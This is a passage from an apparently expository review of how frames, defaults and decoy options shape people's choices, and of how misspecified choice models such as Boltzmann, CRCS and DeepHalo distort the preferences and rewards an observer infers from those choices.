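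About 70% of participants cited one of the sentences comparing girls and boys. In this group, 51% answered "boys" when boys were the implied standard and 29% when girls were. Among the other participants, the figures were 77% and 35%, so the framing effect was nearly twice as large in percentage points. Some of the people who cited the sentences seem to have recognised the stereotype and discounted it, rather than taken the sentences literally and missed the implication. In a second experiment, where the groups had no stereotype attached to them, such as people from Montana and people from Wyoming, citing the sentences no longer went with a smaller framing effect.

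Skill at identifying implications only modestly predicts susceptibility to the frame. On a test with invented groups, people whose answers agreed with the frame had identified 80% of the implications correctly, compared with 70% for the rest (d = 0.35). These experiments measured a belief about ability rather than choices, so they show how a frame can change what people think but don't measure its effect on their choices.

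Cunningham points out that framing effects can survive even when people know the frame was chosen at random. This is harder to interpret, because the surviving effect could be either an inference people cannot switch off or an association. Leong and colleagues randomised their frames without telling anyone, so their results don't distinguish the two, but their design could if modelers were told that a coin toss had decided the wording. If modelers still gave different estimates of the typical player, they would be drawing the inference despite knowing this. If their estimates agreed but ratings of the player still differed, association would be the better explanation.

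The evidence that inference explains the best-known framing effect is also weaker. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

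Sher and McKenzie asked participants which programme they preferred and then had them describe both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A speaker's wording therefore gives some information about their preference. But whichever programme they preferred, participants mentioned both possible outcomes when describing the gamble, whereas the original problem uses a single frame for both options. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know whether information leaked by the wording plays an important part in the original effect.

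### Whether people set defaults deliberately

A default is informative if the people who set defaults tend to pick the option they favour. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found this tendency in their organ-donation experiment with imaginary policymakers, and *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, confirmed it.

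Zlatev and colleagues cast doubt on how general this is. In 11 studies published in 2017, with more than 2,800 participants, they gave people a goal and asked them which of two options to present as the default. In one study, participants played a chief executive who wanted a new employee to take either a job with higher pay or a job with more holiday. Across the studies, people often did no better than chance, even with experience and feedback. They called this default neglect. Jung and colleagues tried three other settings in 2018 and found that people picked the more effective default 65.3% of the time. Zlatev and colleagues replied that those studies had tested people's beliefs about the effects of defaults rather than how people set defaults.

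The wording of the tasks seems to explain much of the disagreement. McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2021) point out in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence* that in the jobs study, choosing a default also meant choosing a description. If the default was the job with more holiday, the text listed higher pay as the advantage of switching. A participant who wanted to promote the better-paid job might well choose that text because it advertised the pay, and so mistakenly make the job with more holiday the default.

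When McKenzie and colleagues repeated the original task with 259 students, only 38.6% chose the better default, significantly worse than chance. Another 265 students saw a simpler version, in which they assigned the employee to one job and the employee could ask to switch, and 61.5% chose the better default. A further experiment with 779 people varied the description separately from the default. Participants did worse than chance with the original wording and better than chance with the alternative.

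People do even better in everyday situations. McKenzie and colleagues asked 146 students to imagine arranging lunch with a friend and wanting to eat at a particular restaurant. They could text "I'll meet you at Restaurant X at noon" and invite the friend to suggest Restaurant Y, or the reverse, and 87.7% proposed their assigned favourite. In a task about the order in which university students take two courses, 77.8% of 167 participants chose the default that suited their assigned goal. Of the 37 who chose the other order, 30 argued for the opposite preference to the one they had been assigned, sometimes because it was their own, so most of the 37 had not misunderstood defaults.

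The strength of the cue therefore varies widely. Suppose the friend has no idea which restaurant the sender prefers. At the rate found in the lunch experiment, the text should make her 88% confident that the proposed restaurant is the sender's favourite. At the rate in the simplified jobs task, a default should make an employee only about 62% confident that the executive favours the default job.

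How much a chooser can learn from a default also depends on the incentives of the person who set it. In a 2013 game by Altmann and colleagues, people set the most helpful default 98% of the time when their interests matched the chooser's. When their interests conflicted, they did so 56% of the time, which was close to random, so the chooser could learn almost nothing from the default.

Part of this dispute does not matter for cue-based accounts. Zlatev and colleagues asked whether people can use defaults to persuade others. But a default is a valid cue as long as the people who set it tend to choose the option they like, even if they do not know that defaults influence anyone. The organ-donation study tests this tendency more directly, because participants set a policy according to their own views.

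### From recommendation to default effect

The replication also confirmed that people read defaults as recommendations. For both organ donation and retirement plans, participants who learned that policymakers had made enrolment the default were more likely to infer that those policymakers would enrol themselves and thought others should too.

People use similar reasoning when they judge someone else's choice. Earlier studies found that people think organ donation means more to donors in countries where donors must sign up than in countries where donation is the default. In the preregistered snack experiment by Liu and colleagues, the parents' pick had a large effect on how adults judged children who took broccoli (r = 0.52, where 1 is the maximum) and almost none on how they judged children who took chocolate (r = 0.045). These findings are evidence of how people explain default effects,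 but people could be wrong about the causes.

A default might also work because switching takes effort, or because people feel they already own the default option and dislike giving it up. Effort cannot be the only cause, because defaults still had a large effect in a 2003 online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein, where people could change their organ donor status with a click. Of those who were donors by default, 82% remained donors, while 42% agreed to donate when the default was not to. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

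These figures are hard to explain by recommendations alone. In the replication's no-default condition, people's inferences about policymakers were closer to those they drew from a default of not enrolling. If these inferences produced the whole default effect, people with no default should choose much like people who are non-donors by default, but in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment they chose much like people who were donors by default. The comparison is rough, because it combines two experiments and having no default may have meant different things in each. Still, it suggests that something besides perceived recommendation kept people from signing up.

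In 2019 Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of d = 0.68, with wide variation. Effects were larger in studies where the default seemed to convey a recommendation or to represent what people already had. This supports both explanations, but it does not show how much each contributes to any particular effect, because the studies differed in many other ways and a single default can do both. For example, automatic enrolment in a workplace pension suggests that the employer approves of saving, and it makes opting out feel like giving up a pension.

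### Attraction and compromise effects

A more basic doubt is how often menu effects occur outside questionnaires. In 2014 Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported on the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that is clearly better than it. They found the effect when researchers described products by numbers, but mostly not when the options were more realistic, such as when pictures replaced numerical ratings. Huber, Payne and Puto, who first reported the effect in 1982, replied that it occurs only under certain conditions. For example, people must be able to see that the decoy is worse, and must not already strongly prefer one of the main options.

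An inference account would predict some of these failures. A quality rating of 70 means little without other ratings to compare it with, whereas people can judge a hotel room from a photograph, so they have less to learn from the menu. But photographs also make it harder to see that one room is strictly worse than another, so the failures are consistent with other theories too. Whichever explanation is right, decoys probably mislead an observer of ordinary purchases less than the laboratory results suggest.

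Decoys could also work by directing attention. Li, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*, propose a model in which the chooser notices each option with some fixed probability, and noticing one option may bring another to mind. She then picks the best available option she has considered, and her preferences never change.

Suppose a shopper prefers camera B to camera A, has an independent 50% chance of noticing each, and buys nothing if she notices neither. She buys B whenever she notices it, which is half the time, and buys A when she notices only A, which is a quarter of the time. Now the shop adds a decoy that resembles A but is worse. If she notices the decoy half the time and it always reminds her of A, she considers A 75% of the time. She still buys B half the time, but her chance of buying A rises to 37.5%. The ratio of B's sales to A's falls from 2:1 to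 4:3, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though she has learned nothing about either camera.

In this model, a decoy affects choices even if it is out of stock. Li and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Soltani and others in which unavailable decoys reversed choices. That doesn't rule out inference, since a shopper can still learn about the market from an unavailable product. A 2021 experiment by Chadd and colleagues is harder to explain by inference. The products had objective payoffs, so participants had nothing to learn about their own tastes, yet they made worse and slower decisions when unavailable products were shown. They were also willing to pay to avoid seeing those products. Distraction seems a better explanation for these results.

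### How much inference explains

Choices alone cannot show whether a decoy changed beliefs or attention, so researchers must also measure beliefs to estimate how much inference contributes. In 1997, Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer used people's judgments of where products stood in the market to calculate how a menu would change choices if it worked only by changing those judgments. The calculated effects were, on average, about two-thirds as large as the attraction and compromise effects they observed. Inference also explained about half of the variation in these effects between product categories. Both figures apply to the products they tested, and people may rely less on the menu for products they know well.

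For frames, the basketball experiment gives a similar but much less precise estimate. The recipients' ratings differed by 1.04 points and the control group's by 1.51, so beliefs alone reproduced 69% of the framing effect. Measured in standard deviations, the share is only about half, because modelers' estimates varied widely and so did the ratings based on them. Leong and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects, but their samples were so small that this is weak evidence that the effects are equal. The plausible range for the recipients' effect, calculated from their reported statistics, is about 0.1 to 2 points, so inference could explain almost none of the framing effect or all of it.

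The design may also misstate the share. Recipients read the estimate as fact and probably gave it more weight than people give to a vague impression of their own. But modelers reported only what they thought about typical players, so if "missed" also suggested that the speaker had a low opinion of this particular player, recipients never learned of it. Separately, the fitted framing effect was about three-quarters smaller for people with perfect quiz scores than for people who scored zero, which suggests that inferences about what is typical account for much of the effect, at least among people who know little about basketball.

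No comparable figure seems to exist for defaults. McKenzie and colleagues write that a default's effect on preferences matches its effect on beliefs, but the experiments they describe show only that people set defaults according to their views and that others infer those views. A modeler–recipient experiment could measure the share. Modelers would see a default and say what they thought the policymaker recommended. Recipients would read that opinion and then choose on a form with no default, so neither effort nor ownership could affect their choices.

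## Recovering preferences from people who follow cues

Suppose a restaurant changes its default side dish from week to week. When salad is the default, 80% of diners take salad, and when fries are the default, 40% take salad. From these orders, an observer can reach three different answers about how much the diners like salad, depending on how her choice model treats the default.

### Three models, one set of orders

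The answers are easier to compare on one scale, the log-odds of salad, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of diners who take salad to diners who take fries. In the Boltzmann model it equals β[r(salad) − r(fries)], so zero means indifference and a positive number means a preference for salad.

The first observer uses a noisy-rational model that ignores context, and she has receipts only from weeks when salad was the default. Four diners took salad for every one who took fries, so she infers a taste for salad of log 4, or 1.39. With only the other weeks' receipts, she would infer −0.41 and conclude that diners prefer fries. If she pooled equal numbers of receipts from both kinds of week, she would find that 60% of diners took salad and infer a taste of 0.41, which describes neither kind of week.

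An inertia model assumes instead that a fixed share of diners, i, keep whatever the default is, while the rest choose freely and take salad with probability p. Then

i + (1 − i)p = 0.8 when salad is the default, and (1 − i)p = 0.4 when fries are

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives i = 0.4, so p is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Diners who choose freely take salad twice as often as fries, so their taste for salad over fries is log 2, or 0.69.

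In a cue model every diner responds to the default a little. It adds s to the log-odds of salad when salad is the default and subtracts s when fries are. If d is the taste for salad,

d + s = 1.39 and d − s = −0.41

so d = 0.49 and s = 0.90. These diners like salad about a third as much as the context-blind model implied, and the default affects them more than their taste does.

The inertia and cue models both fit the orders perfectly, but this is no evidence for either, since each has two unknowns and only two figures to match. Under the inertia model, 40% of diners have revealed nothing about their tastes, whereas under the cue model every order is informative once the observer has allowed for the default.

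### The coin-toss test

The restaurant could distinguish the two models by choosing the default with a coin toss and telling diners so. Diners who keep any default will keep this one, so the inertia model still predicts 80% and 40%. In the cue model, diners learn nothing about the salad from a random default, so s falls to zero. The log-odds are then 0.49, or 62% salad, whichever dish is the default.

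| Model | Taste for salad | Ordinary default (salad / fries) | Coin-toss default (salad / fries) | No default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational, blind to context | 1.39 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% |
| Inertia | 0.69 | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% | 67% |
| Cue | 0.49 | 80% / 40% | 62% / 62% | 62% |

Removing the default altogether is a much weaker test than assigning a salad default by coin toss. With no default, the inertia model predicts 67% and the cue model 62%. Even if the observer knew these predictions exactly, she would need more than 800 diners for an 80% chance of telling them apart at the usual 5% significance level. With the salad default, the predictions are 80% and 62%, and about 50 diners would be enough. Diners may also infer something from the absence of a default, as people seemed to in the organ-donation experiments.

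If the effect disappears, the announcement itself may be the reason, because it draws attention to the default, and diners who had kept the default without noticing might now make a choice. A better design gives some diners a note saying that a coin toss picks the default side dish, and others a note saying that the chef picks it. Both notes draw attention to the default, but only the chef's choice could be a recommendation.

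If the default's effect survives the note, it is harder still to interpret. Inertia predicts this, but so does encapsulated inference, in which a fast judgment keeps using a cue that the diner consciously knows to be worthless. Diners may also have disbelieved the note. Experimenters could vary the effort of switching, which should matter if inertia comes from effort but not if the default has changed how good the salad seems. They could also give the same diner both versions of the form. Seeing the two side by side should weaken the default's effect if encapsulated inference is the cause, whereas a diner who simply keeps defaults would keep the default on both forms.

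The effect could also partly survive, in which case the size of the remaining effect is useful. Suppose 71% take salad under the coin toss when salad is the default, and 51% take it when fries are the default. A mixed model fits all four figures if 20% of diners are inert and the rest have a taste of 0.55 and a cue effect of 0.55. Because this model has only three unknowns, it could have failed to fit the four figures, unlike the two simple models.

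### Defaults that people know to be uninformative

Two experiments come close to the coin toss. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked about a thousand people, mostly well educated and around 50 years old, to fill in a hypothetical form about their end-of-life medical care. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form had either comfort or longer life already ticked. Among people who knew nothing about the defaults beforehand, 46.9% chose comfort when it was the default and 30.2% when longer life was. Among people who learned in advance that the study was about defaults and that another group had the opposite one, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%.

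So more than half of the effect remained, 9.5 points out of 16.7. It was statistically significant for the average of the five treatments, but for only one of them individually. The warning may also have prompted some people to resist the default, which would shrink the effect without changing what they inferred from it. On a broader question about the goal of their care, more than three quarters of each group chose comfort and the default made no difference, perhaps because people already knew what they wanted.

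Neither simple model easily explains the results of a further stage of the experiment. People who had not been forewarned about the defaults learned of them after finishing, then filled in a new form with nothing ticked. Choosing the old default now saved no effort, and it was no longer a credible recommendation. Yet 47.3% of those who had started with the comfort default chose comfort, compared with 36.3% of the others. They may have wanted to be consistent with their first answers, or the first form may have changed how they saw the treatments.

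Momsen and Schneider (2022), in *Motivated Reasoning, Information Avoidance, and Default Bias*, told participants that a computer had picked the default at random. About 2,300 people chose between two ways of dividing $100 among charities, with a 1% chance that the donation would be made. One option looked better at first but gave money to organisations that the participant had ranked last. With full information and no default, 49.6% chose it. When the computer had made it the default, 75.9% kept it, and so did 75.8% of those who had picked it as their own default from partial information.

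A recommendation cannot explain this result, because nobody made one. The inertia model fits if just over half of participants were inert. But Momsen and Schneider had deliberately made choosing tedious by having people copy a list of letters in reverse order, so inertia was more likely than usual. They think that defaults also change how people treat information. Learning about the unwelcome charities cut the share choosing that option by 33 percentage points when there was no default and by 22 when it was the default. The simple inertia model also predicts such a gap, since inert people ignore what they learn. Momsen and Schneider reply that they found the same pattern when the better option was the default and people had to switch to choose badly.

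Neither experiment supports a model in which defaults affect choices only because people consciously treat them as evidence. An observer should probably start with a model that also includes inertia, and estimate from the data how much of the effect is due to it.

### Fitting tastes and cues together

The restaurant example assumed that the two defaults are equally strong signals in opposite directions, which is rarely true. The diner described earlier believed that restaurants make salad the default 80% of the time when it is good and 30% of the time when it is ordinary. For her, a salad default multiplies the odds that the salad is good by 8/3, and a fries default multiplies them by 2/7. The logarithms of these factors are +0.98 and −1.25, so the fries default is stronger evidence.

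A more general cue model uses these signals directly. Let m(c) be what context c signals about the salad, measured separately, and let k be the weight that diners give to the signal:

log-odds of salad in context c = d + k m(c)

With signals of 0.98 and −1.25, the same orders give k = 0.80 and d = 0.60. The estimated taste rises from 0.49 to 0.60, and the predicted share under a coin toss rises from 62% to 65%. Misjudging what a context signals therefore leads to a wrong estimate of what people like.

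With real data the observer infers d and k together by Bayes' rule:

P(d, k | choices) ∝ P(d) P(k) × product over all choices of P(choice | d, k, m(c))

An analyst should estimate taste and the effect of context together. If she estimates taste first and corrects for context afterwards, any part of the cue's effect that she has already attributed to taste will distort the correction. If she suspects inertia, she adds the inertia parameter i to the unknowns.

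This works only if contexts vary. From receipts for salad weeks alone, the observer learns only that d + 0.98k = 1.39, which is as consistent with a strong taste for salad and no cue effect as with no taste for salad and a strong cue effect. The variation must also be unrelated to what people like. If the restaurant makes salad the default at branches near gyms, the observer will mistake gym-goers' tastes for an effect of the default.

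The type of variation needed depends on the rival explanations. In *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) model a chooser who pays only partial attention to each attribute, such as price or screen size, and learns nothing from the menu. One version of the model can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. In another, people are likely to choose a default, such as buying nothing, when they have many attributes to consider. To estimate attention separately from preference, the observer needs choices made when people see one attribute at a time. Online shops may already have such data, because customers filter products by a single attribute.

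To measure m(c), the observer asks people what they infer from a context, preferably people other than those whose choices the observer wants to explain. Leong and colleagues did this for frames in their basketball experiment. But surveys capture only the inferences that people can report. Cunningham predicts that people will be bad at saying how changing a cue would affect their own judgment, such as whether they would value a whisky equally at another price. If part of the inference is unconscious, the survey will understate the signal, and the fitted k will compensate by being too large. This does little harm until the cue's meaning changes, because the conscious and unconscious parts of the inference may then respond differently.

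Observers should also record who set the context and why. Liu and colleagues argue that people have less reason to defer to a default picked by a random employee than to one picked by a nutritionist, and they predict that people will adjust less for the employee's default when judging someone else's tastes. An analyst who knows only that salad was the default cannot tell these cases apart.

Even with all this information, d describes what diners would choose if the default told them nothing, so it still reflects their prior beliefs about restaurant salads, which may be wrong. To learn what they would choose if they knew the food, the observer could look at regular customers, on whom the default should have little effect as a cue. But regulars may like the food more than other people do, so their tastes are only a rough guide to everyone else's. Whether a cue's effect should count as part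 of what someone truly prefers is a separate question.

### Inferring utility through a cognitive model

Existing programs that learn from context-dependent choices deal mostly with menus. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu, Howes and colleagues, starts from a model by Howes and colleagues in which a chooser who is unsure of her own calculations also relies on simple comparisons between options.

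The chooser compares every pair of options on each feature, such as price. She may treat close values as equal, and she sometimes gets a comparison wrong. The observer sees the menu and the choice but not her comparisons or calculations. To find the probability of a choice, he has to work out what she would have concluded from each thing she might have perceived and average over all these possibilities, and neither step has a usable formula.

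De Peuter and colleagues therefore trained two neural networks on simulated choosers. One predicts what a chooser would conclude from her perceptions, and the other predicts how often she would pick each option from a menu. The second network, which they call CRCS, replaces the Boltzmann formula in Bayes' rule. The observer can then infer the chooser's utility function together with how noisy her calculations and comparisons are.

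They compared CRCS with Bradley–Terry (extended to larger menus) and with the linear context logit, in which the weight on each feature shifts with the average features of the menu. They also built LC-CRCS, which adds these shifting weights to CRCS. The data were real people's choices among three hotels, between two voting districts (judged on compactness), among six hypothetical cars, and among three rental properties (judged on value). The scores below are average log losses on choices not used to fit the models, so lower is better.

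| Task | Guessing | Bradley–Terry | Linear context logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 1.099 | 0.944 | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| Voting districts | 0.693 | 0.638 | 0.614 | 0.627 | 0.610 |
| Cars | 1.792 | 1.593 | 1.563 | 1.573 | 1.591 |
| Rental properties | 1.099 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.605 |

LC-CRCS did significantly better than the older models on every task except the cars, where the linear context logit did best. The gains were small. For hotels, LC-CRCS typically gave the option people chose a probability of 41%, compared with 39% under Bradley–Terry. De Peuter and colleagues attribute the poor result on cars to a shortage of training menus, as they could not generate realistic new menus when some features depended on the participant. A fifth model, in which people compare only the features that vary most, was barely distinguishable from Bradley–Terry.

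A model can predict choices better without inferring preferences more accurately, and the voting districts allow a rare check. Other participants had ranked sets of districts by compactness, so the researchers could compare those rankings with the rankings implied by each inferred utility function. On a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, the linear context logit 0.29, LC-CRCS 0.53 and CRCS 0.62. This is the strongest evidence that modelling how people compare options can help an observer infer their preferences more accurately.

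But these scores depended on extra assumptions. Without them, the linear context logit scored −0.36, CRCS −0.17 and LC-CRCS −0.04, all worse than Bradley–Terry, although all three had predicted choices better. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness, and that the flexible models wrongly fitted these differences as context effects. They corrected this by penalising large context effects in the linear context logit, and by using priors that made the cognitive models treat disagreement as noise in calculating utility. They tuned these settings on one of the six sets of rankings and included that set in the final test, so the reported scores may be somewhat too high.

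The cognitive model's advantage was clearer when data were scarce. The rental study had between 530 and 1,060 choices from each participant. The researchers used each model to pick the 25 most informative questions for each of 75 participants, revealing the recorded answers one at a time. From the first answer onwards, CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the remaining choices significantly better than the other models. The linear context logit could learn some of the same menu effects, but it needed many more answers. In three further tests, on car frames, drainage networks and chemical synthesis, the method learned enough to make good recommendations, but the users were simulated and followed the model.

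### DeepHalo

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, make no assumption about why menus affect choices. They let the utility of option j depend on the whole menu S and split it into parts:

u_j(S) = v_j + Σ v_j(k) + Σ v_j(k, l) + …

v_j is the option's own utility. The first sum adds the effect of each other option on the menu, the second adds the effect of each pair of other options, and so on. The usual softmax then turns the resulting utilities into choice probabilities. An attraction effect appears as a positive v_j(k), where k is the decoy, and a compromise effect as a positive v_j(k, l), where k and l are the extremes on either side of j. A neural network learns all the parts, and the researcher can limit how many options may interact.

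Hypothetical market shares for four soft drinks, first used by Batsell and Polking in 1985, illustrate the method. When only Coke and 7-Up are on sale, each has 50% of the market. When Pepsi joins them, Coke's share falls to 1% while 7-Up keeps its 50%, because customers who want a cola nearly always choose Pepsi. The log-odds of Coke against 7-Up fall from 0 to −3.9. The network correctly recovers this effect of Pepsi.

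The choices cannot show whether Pepsi made Coke less attractive or 7-Up more attractive, since only differences in utility affect the probabilities. Even a two-option menu, the smallest that can reveal anything, may not show context-free taste, because each option may change how the other looks. DeepHalo can estimate how people choose between two drinks when no others are offered, but it cannot establish that these choices reflect what they really prefer.

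DeepHalo predicts choices well. On 81,086 trips in London, where people could walk, cycle, drive or take public transport, its log loss on unseen trips was 0.643 (lower is better), compared with 0.864 for the multinomial logit and 0.649 for the best rival network. On 275,609 hotel searches from Expedia, with up to 38 hotels each, DeepHalo scored 2.526, the logit 2.624 and the best rival network 2.534. However, much of the improvement over the logit doesn't come from modelling how the other options on a menu affect choice. RUMnet, a neural network that gives each option a utility that doesn't depend on the other options, scored 0.683 on the London trips, about four fifths of the way from the logit's score to DeepHalo's.

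A version of DeepHalo limited to effects of single options and pairs fitted data on shopping trips around San Francisco almost as well as the full version (1.534 against 1.533 on the training data), so more complicated interactions may be unnecessary. But travel menus probably differ partly because people differ. If people without a car are also more willing to cycle, the network could record this as an effect of removing the car from the menu. Randomly assigning menus would prevent this error, which can't be detected from the prediction scores.

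Both methods can represent menu effects that the Boltzmann model rules out, but they would handle a change in circumstances differently. Suppose shoppers learn that a shop now stocks decoys on purpose. DeepHalo would have to learn the new behaviour from new choices. In CRCS, the chooser's conclusions depend on which menus she expects to see, so a researcher could change those expectations, retrain the networks and predict the new behaviour before observing it. De Peuter and colleagues did not test this, and their model does not represent defaults, the wording of an offer or the motives of whoever wrote the menu.

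### Costs and gains

With six measures for each voting district, Bradley–Terry has six weights to estimate. CRCS adds eight parameters for the chooser's noise and how finely she compares, and LC-CRCS adds another 36 for the shifting weights, for a total of 50. In DeepHalo's decomposition, the number of possible effects on each option doubles with every option added to the menu, reaching 1,024 for a menu of 11. The network doesn't estimate each effect separately, but Zhang and colleagues still used 1.24 million choices and between 200,000 and 500,000 parameters in one test with synthetic data.

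CRCS also takes more computation than Bradley–Terry. With a weighted sum of features, Bradley–Terry has no misleading local optima, so fitting it once is enough. A CRCS fit can get stuck in one, and De Peuter and colleagues repeated some fits from up to 50 starting points. They needed up to five million combinations of parameter values to represent what they had learned about one participant. CRCS also needs new networks for each kind of task and each menu size. An observer who wants to predict next month's orders at the same restaurant with the same default may reasonably decide that Bradley–Terry is good enough.

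The extra effort is most worthwhile when a cue's meaning is about to change. If diners learn that the restaurant makes salad the default because it is cheap to prepare, the context-blind and inertia models still predict 80% in salad weeks. The cue model predicts about 62% if diners now ignore the default, and less if they take it as a bad sign.

People do respond to such changes. In *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2015) describe a laboratory game in which choosers guessed whether most of nine cards were red or black. Each chooser had some private evidence and saw a default picked by someone with evidence of their own. These default-setters gave honest advice less often when their interests conflicted with the chooser's. Choosers accepted 90% of defaults when the setter's interests matched theirs, 74% when they partly matched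 and 58% when they conflicted. An observer who measured the effect of defaults in the first group and assumed it was fixed would have badly overestimated it in the last.

Part of this fall would happen even if choosers never thought about motives, because a less honest default more often contradicts the chooser's own evidence. The differences between choosers are more informative. Those with weak evidence relied heavily on defaults from setters who at least partly shared their interests, while those with strong evidence almost always rejected a default that contradicted it. From two experiments and a representative survey, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) likewise conclude in *Communicating through Defaults* that acceptance depends on both the setter's interests and the chooser's information. In the 2015 paper, however, choosers with middling evidence followed defaults from setters with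 conflicting interests somewhat too often and earned less as a result, so a cue model that assumes perfect inference would overstate how much people adjust their choices to the setter's interests.

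## What a wrong choice model does to the inferred preferences

Random error alone does limited damage to an observer's conclusions, because people who make random errors still choose their favourite option most often. A cue, however, can make them choose a different option most often. Suppose diners value fries 0.5 more than salad, but making salad the default adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing it. The log-odds of choosing salad are then −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so 73% of diners choose it.

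An observer who uses the Boltzmann model and ignores the default has to solve

β[r(salad) − r(fries)] = 1

If she sets β to 1, she infers that salad is worth one unit more than fries. At β = 0.5 she infers a difference of two units, and at β = 3 a third of a unit. Every positive β gives the wrong sign, because the diners actually prefer fries. To get the true difference she would need a β of −2, which would mean that diners tend to choose whatever they like less.

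More orders of the same kind only make her more certain. Suppose she sets β to 1 and considers two hypotheses, that salad is worth 0.5 more than fries and that it is worth 0.5 less. Each order of salad multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, which is false, by 1.65, and each order of fries divides them by 1.65. After ten orders, seven of them for salad, the odds are about 7 to 1. After 100 orders, 73 of them for salad, they are about ten billion to 1. Lowering β to 0.1 would only delay the same false certainty until 1,000 orders. She would do better to measure β on diners whose preferences she already knows, as Ghosal and colleagues propose. If the default affected those diners too, the best-fitting non-negative β would be zero, and she would learn nothing from the orders rather than something false.

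### Short-sightedness mistaken for noise

Researchers can't easily measure this damage in real people, because they don't know what those people's rewards are. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, therefore simulated the choosers. They started with a planner that solves the Bellman equation and changed one part of it at a time. Some choosers were too optimistic, or misjudged how random the world was. Others had a distorted sense of gains and losses, cared about the best moment of an experience instead of the total, or looked only a few steps ahead. An observer watched up to 30 actions and inferred the reward by Bayes' rule.

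When the observer knew the bias, a biased chooser often revealed more than a perfectly rational one. In one example, a grid contains a hole, a reward of 4 that takes a detour to reach, and a nearer reward worth either 1 or nothing. A rational chooser goes round the hole towards the 4 in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from her path what the nearer reward is worth. A chooser who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer reward only when it is worth 1, so an observer who knows she is short-sighted can tell which value it has.

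The same thing happened in a simulation of a driver merging into traffic. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the observer typically gave the true reward a probability of 25%, no better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to 50%. Random error can help in a similar way, as it did with the film viewer whose occasional choice of a comedy showed how she ranked the genres she liked less.

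These gains depend on the observer knowing the chooser's bias. When the observer assumed Boltzmann errors instead, the inferences became far worse, and sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. In the grid, for example, a chooser who looks at most four steps ahead goes for the small nearby reward because she cannot see the large one. An observer who thinks she can see both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Across the simulations, using the wrong model made the inferences worse by much more than having a chooser whose bias was hard to learn from.

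Some of this loss may have come from overconfidence, since the observer used a high fixed β of 10. A rough model of the bias often avoided much of the loss. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann errors. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on later rewards, was better than assuming noise. But each simulated chooser had only one bias, from a list the researchers wrote, and real people probably have several at once.

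### When a small error stays small

No model of human choice will be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough for inferring preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question. They measure a choice model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predicted choice probabilities from the true ones, which is zero when the two match and grows as the predictions get worse.

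A model can predict everyone's behaviour almost exactly and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. Suppose people set a slider between 0 and 1, and a number θ describes their taste, with people near 1 liking high settings and people near 0 liking low ones. The observer sees one person choose the top of the slider and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 are also strongly attracted to a very narrow band of settings at the top, a quirk that the observer's model leaves out. If the band is narrow enough, they rarely choose a setting in it, so the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour. Yet they still choose those settings far more often than the model predicts, and the best explanation of this one choice is a θ near 0. Hong and colleagues prove that a quirk like this exists for any set of observations and any continuous range of actions.

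They also explain that it is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data happened to fall, and the person must be strongly drawn to one setting but not to the settings right beside it. New observations would nearly always fall outside that narrow range and correct the mistake.

The encouraging result rules out such quirks with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising some reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition, on average over datasets,

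(error in the reward)² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence of the choice model)

where c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to changes in the reward. Improving the choice model therefore lowers the ceiling on the error in the reward.

The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The condition holds in the salad example if tastes stay within a limited range, yet the observer still gets the sign of the preference wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only limits the error in the inferred preference in proportion to the error in the choice model, and her model is badly wrong. Given the diners' true tastes, it predicts that 38% will take salad, when 73% do. If the default added only 0.2 to the log-odds, it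 would shift the inferred preference by only 0.2, and would reverse the sign only for people close to indifferent.

The constant of proportionality can also be very large. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that results from using the wrong discount factor. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their upper bound is about 167. In the salad example, a divergence of about 0.26 was enough to reverse a preference. The true divergence may be far below the bound, but a bound this high does not rule out such a reversal.

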